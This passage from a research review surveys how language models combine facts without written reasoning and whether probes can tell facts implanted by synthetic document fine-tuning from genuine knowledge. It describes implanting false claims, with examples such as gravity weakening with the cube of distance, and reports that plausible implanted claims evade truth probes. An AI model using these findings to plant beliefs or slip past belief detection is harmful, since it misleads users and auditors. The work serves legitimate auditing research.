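To see when the model identified Lennon, the researchers took the vector at "Imagine" from each layer and inserted it into another prompt that asked the model to describe an entity. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the description first named the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the original question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In the successful cases, the final answer first became readable at the last position around layer 13.5. The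 method found the bridge entity in only 46% of cases, so these averages leave out many questions.

Biran and colleagues concluded that the first step takes place in early layers and the second in later ones, which may no longer contain the necessary knowledge. They tested this by moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same position, which they call back-patching. For questions where the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, back-patching between some pair of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and position. As with self-patching, these figures depend on choosing the best pair after seeing the answer.

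Dai and colleagues' best patch at the subject recovered about 34% of the chaining questions that LLaMA 3.1 8B got wrong about newly learned biomedical facts. Biran and colleagues' best patch at the subject recovered 39% of LLaMA 3 8B's failures on pretrained facts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and tested different pairs of layers, but the similar figures give no sign that this obstacle is specific to fine-tuning.

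*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the failures on known facts differently. It found that even when the model could answer each question separately, the early layers often didn't retrieve enough of the information needed for the later step. If so, the problem begins before the late layers run out of usable knowledge.

How often models combine pretrained facts also depends on the subject matter. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Countries appear in many facts, both as answers and as subjects, so models may get more practice using them as bridges.

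*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also links the ability to combine facts to what the model saw in training. In its data on 100,000 people, models could name a person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday. But for a held-out group, they almost always failed when asked for the friend's birthday in one step.

Newer models are much better at combining pretrained facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to someone's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's 60% was with filler text in the prompt, a count from 1 to 300 that gave it more tokens to process before answering. Without the filler, it scored 46%.

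*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani) reports an informal test of 24 prompts in which GPT-6 Astra could do roughly four or five steps without writing them out, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped layers help by letting the model retrieve facts from the early layers more than once. The small looped models support that explanation, but Astra differs from Sol in other ways, and the prompts covered only facts the models had already learned.

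## Whether probes can tell fine-tuned facts from pretrained ones

A model that answers "Paris" and "Copperton" equally readily might still represent the two facts differently. Its vectors could contain a sign that it learned "Andoria" late in training, or that a claim it learned late is false. Either sign could be present regardless of which layers' weights store the fact. Researchers have used linear probes to look for both.

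The two signs need different tests. Andoria doesn't exist, so claims about its capital can't show whether a probe detects truth. Studies of that question therefore teach models false claims about real things.

### Implanting false claims

Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

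| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
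| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | None |

Claims set after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining data ends, are the most like Copperton because the model has learned nothing that contradicts them.

They compared SDF with prompting and model editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim and used the most convincing one. For model editing, they split each claim's background story into single-sentence facts and then applied AlphaEdit.

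Prompted and SDF models both applied the claims in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Edited models mostly failed to do this, as would be expected from such local edits. Prompted models often dropped a claim when another model argued against it or when told that they had been trained on something false. SDF models usually kept it, except for some egregious claims. The probability that the unmodified model gave a claim explained around 60% of the variation in most measures of SDF's success.

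### Standard truth probes

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents a claim as true or has only learned to repeat it, so Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes. They trained the probes on 200 statements about the categories of real entities, such as whether a named airline is a company. Each statement was a question with two options and a right or wrong answer. Each probe read the vector at the answer's last token in layer 35.

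They then gave the probe questions about the implanted claims and measured how often it labeled the false answer true and the true answer false. For the cake claim, this meant labeling 450°F true and 350°F false.

For both SDF and prompting, the probe reversed the labels for most claims outside the egregious class. Training on the documents therefore led the probe to classify the correct answer as false, as well as the new claim as true.

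The prompting result complicates this, because prompted models abandoned their claims so easily. The probe may measure only which answer the model currently treats as correct, which a prompt can change without changing any weights. Or the prompt may really change what the model believes, at least during the conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the second possibility seriously in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

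The probe detected some of the difference in robustness. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false, the probe's readings for the implanted claims shifted away from "true" more in prompted models than in SDF models.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Training on 40,000 documents written as if cakes bake at 450°F makes that statement much more likely as text. A probe that tracked likelihood would then label it true whether or not the model believed it.

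### When fine-tuning blurs true and false

A probe can also label a new claim true because fine-tuning has weakened the model's distinction between true and false claims, which the probe relies on. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found this kind of damage, which it calls reality drift, in models trained on synthetic documents about hidden behaviours. The models became more likely to treat invented things as real, including things the documents never mentioned.

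The study measured this in two ways. It asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. It also applied truth probes, trained on unrelated facts, to statements that an entity exists. The table shows how many percentage points higher real entities scored than made-up ones in Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Direct question | Truth probe |
|---|---:|---:|
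| Before SDF | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| SDF on the chat model | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| SDF on the base model, with the weight change added to the chat model | 69.7 | 18.6 |

With SDF on the chat model, the probe's average score for real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while its score for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. So a false claim can come to resemble true statements partly because true statements have become less distinct from false ones.

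This probably affected Slocum and colleagues' main models less. Each synthetic document in their training data began with a tag that the models didn't have to predict, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found that such a tag removed most of the drift on direct questions.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives evidence that a general loss of the distinction isn't the whole explanation. It used a Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output. The researchers fitted the lens on the original Qwen3-8B and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's readout while a model stated a claim.

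In an SDF model, these words appeared for false claims it had not been trained on, but much less for the claim it had. The model could still represent claims as false, but apparently not the implanted one. Part of this difference might come from the test, because another model wrote the text about the untrained claims. However, the results were similar when the researchers applied the lens only to the prompt.

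A low falsity reading doesn't guarantee a stable belief. The same study trained a model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Falsity words were nearly absent for these claims too, yet the model defended them less firmly than SDF models defended theirs.

### Probes trained to catch implanted claims

A standard truth probe measures whether an implanted claim resembles a true statement along one direction, but the claim could differ from true statements along another. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained what they call adversarial probes, whose training data included examples of implanted claims.

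They used SDF to teach a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B both false and true claims, and added topics that they had left alone:

| Topics | Number | Claim in the synthetic documents |
|---|---:|---|
| Implanted false facts | 20 | False |
| Implanted true facts | 20 | True |
| Other facts | 20 | No documents |

The probe classified statements as true or false from the vectors in layer 15. It was trained on 59 of the 60 topics and tested on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the answers. The implanted true facts served as a control. Without them, the probe could have identified the false claims by detecting signs of synthetic documents or recent training instead of falsehood.

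The probes caught most of the implanted false claims, but they missed all those set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can implant a sufficiently plausible false claim so that linear probes cannot distinguish it from genuine knowledge.

They also repeated the test without the implanted true facts, so that the probe could use signs of synthetic documents or recent training. The probe then caught more of the claims set before the cutoff, but still missed two of them and all the claims set after the cutoff.

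For the claims most like Copperton, the probes found no usable mark of either falsehood or late learning. This is limited evidence that no mark exists, because the main list included only five such claims and failure at one layer doesn't rule out a mark elsewhere. The real events behind these claims were also surprising, so the unmodified Llama 70B already tended to favour the false versions. If the smaller model did too, its vectors may have looked much the same before any fine-tuning.

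The successful detections are also ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Among the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light, and counted against a claim being true. Features for normal or conventional things counted in favour.

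The last group probably reflects how the documents were written. Words that express surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, apparently because the language model writing them kept presenting the claims as unexpected. The probe may have learned to detect that tone. As Slocum and colleagues point out, a probe's ability to separate an implanted claim from a true one therefore does not by itself show that the model disbelieves the implanted one.

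### Signs of when a name was learned

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested directly for signs of late learning, without involving truth. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that nothing in pretraining could identify the person. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes over each.

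After the last stage, they asked the model questions such as "What does sjdhf mean?", which had not appeared in training, and saved the vectors. Let cₖ be the average vector for people from stage k. They defined a direction

r = average of (c₁ − c₆)

where the average is over several training runs and prompts. They then projected all six group averages onto a plane that included r. The averages fell roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. Independent runs with different invented names gave nearly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

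Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether probes could tell which group a person belonged to, because the averages could be in order even if individuals from different groups overlapped too much to tell apart. They trained probes on 80% of the people in two groups and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, but groups from neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The signal was strongest in the upper half of the model, at the end of the name and at the last token before the answer.

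They then tried to find out what the direction represents:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train again on one earlier group | That group moves to the "most recent" end |
| Give one group 15 passes instead of 5 | That group moves further towards the "recent" end |
| Train 30 more passes on all groups mixed together | Probe accuracy falls to about 63% |
| Mix all the groups from the start | Probe accuracy is 50%, the level of guessing |
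| Probe the model before any fine-tuning | Probe accuracy is 50% |

The first result shows that the direction doesn't record only when the model first saw a name. It can't record only the most recent exposure either, because some of the order remained after 30 passes in which the model saw every group equally recently.

The probes might also be detecting greater confidence in the model about recent names. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected people from an early and a late group so that the two sets matched on six properties of the vectors, such as length, and trained new probes on them. They did the same with seven properties of the model's output scores, including measures of confidence. In both tests, matching reduced accuracy more than randomly discarding the same number of people did, but only at two of the ten token positions tested. Measures based on longer generated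 answers explained a few more percentage points of the accuracy at most positions.

These controls make a simple confidence effect unlikely, but a broader kind of familiarity could still explain the result. A direction that separated names the model had seen from names it hadn't also put the six groups in order. When the model has forgotten more about the earlier groups, it may be hard to separate how recently it learned a fact from how well it knows it.

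The mark that probes detect also seems to belong to the name more than to the individual fact. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in two training stages but used different questions in each, perhaps about birth date in the first and occupation in the second. Probes could tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and not at all after further mixed training. A fine-tuned fact about France, which appears throughout training, might therefore be much harder for a probe to identify as fine-tuned than one about Andoria.

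This may help explain why the adversarial probes missed some claims. They had to distinguish between two answers about the same subject, so a sign that the subject was recent would be present for both and wouldn't help separate them.

All six groups came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't directly compare pretrained facts with fine-tuned ones. A direction built from only the last two stages also put the earlier four in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the same approach might recover the order of pretraining data, but they didn't test this. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA, where accuracy was about 85%, but they didn't test larger models.

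### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a mark on text that has nothing to do with the new facts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 web texts. They took the vectors for the first five tokens from the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each position:

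δ = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They translated δ into tokens and, in a separate test, added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it wrote. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". With the multiple of δ added, the model began to write baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

A GPT-5 agent had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. Twenty of the models had learned false claims through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). When the agent could see the differences between each model before and after fine-tuning and use up to five test prompts, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 test prompts.

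Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them all a little better by always making baking-related words more likely. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's vectors along δ with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfitted, but not in the Gemma model, whose vectors had changed more overall.

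Mixing ordinary text into the training data should then weaken the trace, because a constant bias towards baking no longer helps in training. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts. Even the smallest amount considerably reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the level for naming the general topic. But the added text also weakened learning of the false claims, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of the original model.

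A later method shows that mixing doesn't remove the trace completely. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' output scores instead of their activations. For each position in ordinary text, it listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. This found more relevant tokens than comparing activations did at every mixing ratio, including a ratio of two web texts to each synthetic document.

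Some of the findings were about format. Grouping the tokens from a model trained on claims about baking and computer code produced one group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents.

These traces show what a model's fine-tuning was about, but not whether a particular fact came from it. The shift appears even on unrelated text, and finding it requires comparing the model with the original. The shift also seems to depend on how narrow the training data are. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which is also fine-tuning. A model that learned Andoria's capital as one of thousands of varied facts might show no trace.

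### Whether the model uses the information

The model may not use the signs these probes find, which is a limitation of any probe, although readability did predict new learning in Mehri and Schütze's experiments. *Did you lie?* (2026), which discusses how to establish what a model believes, notes that it is hard to get sufficiently reliable and general evidence from inside the model.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to use the training-order signal. They fine-tuned a model on data about two groups of people, one group after the other, then trained it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" for some of them. For people left out of this extra training, the model answered correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the information is available to its later layers. The researchers don't claim that models use it without such training.

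Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models, with no extra training, to name the false claim they had recently learned. Some models trained only on the synthetic documents could. But when the researchers asked for a recently learned true claim, the models named the implanted claim about as often. They seem to have been reporting whatever was most prominent after fine-tuning rather than identifying a false claim. Mixing in web text and tagging the synthetic documents almost eliminated these correct guesses. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was often more effective, probably because the documents had often described the claim as surprising.
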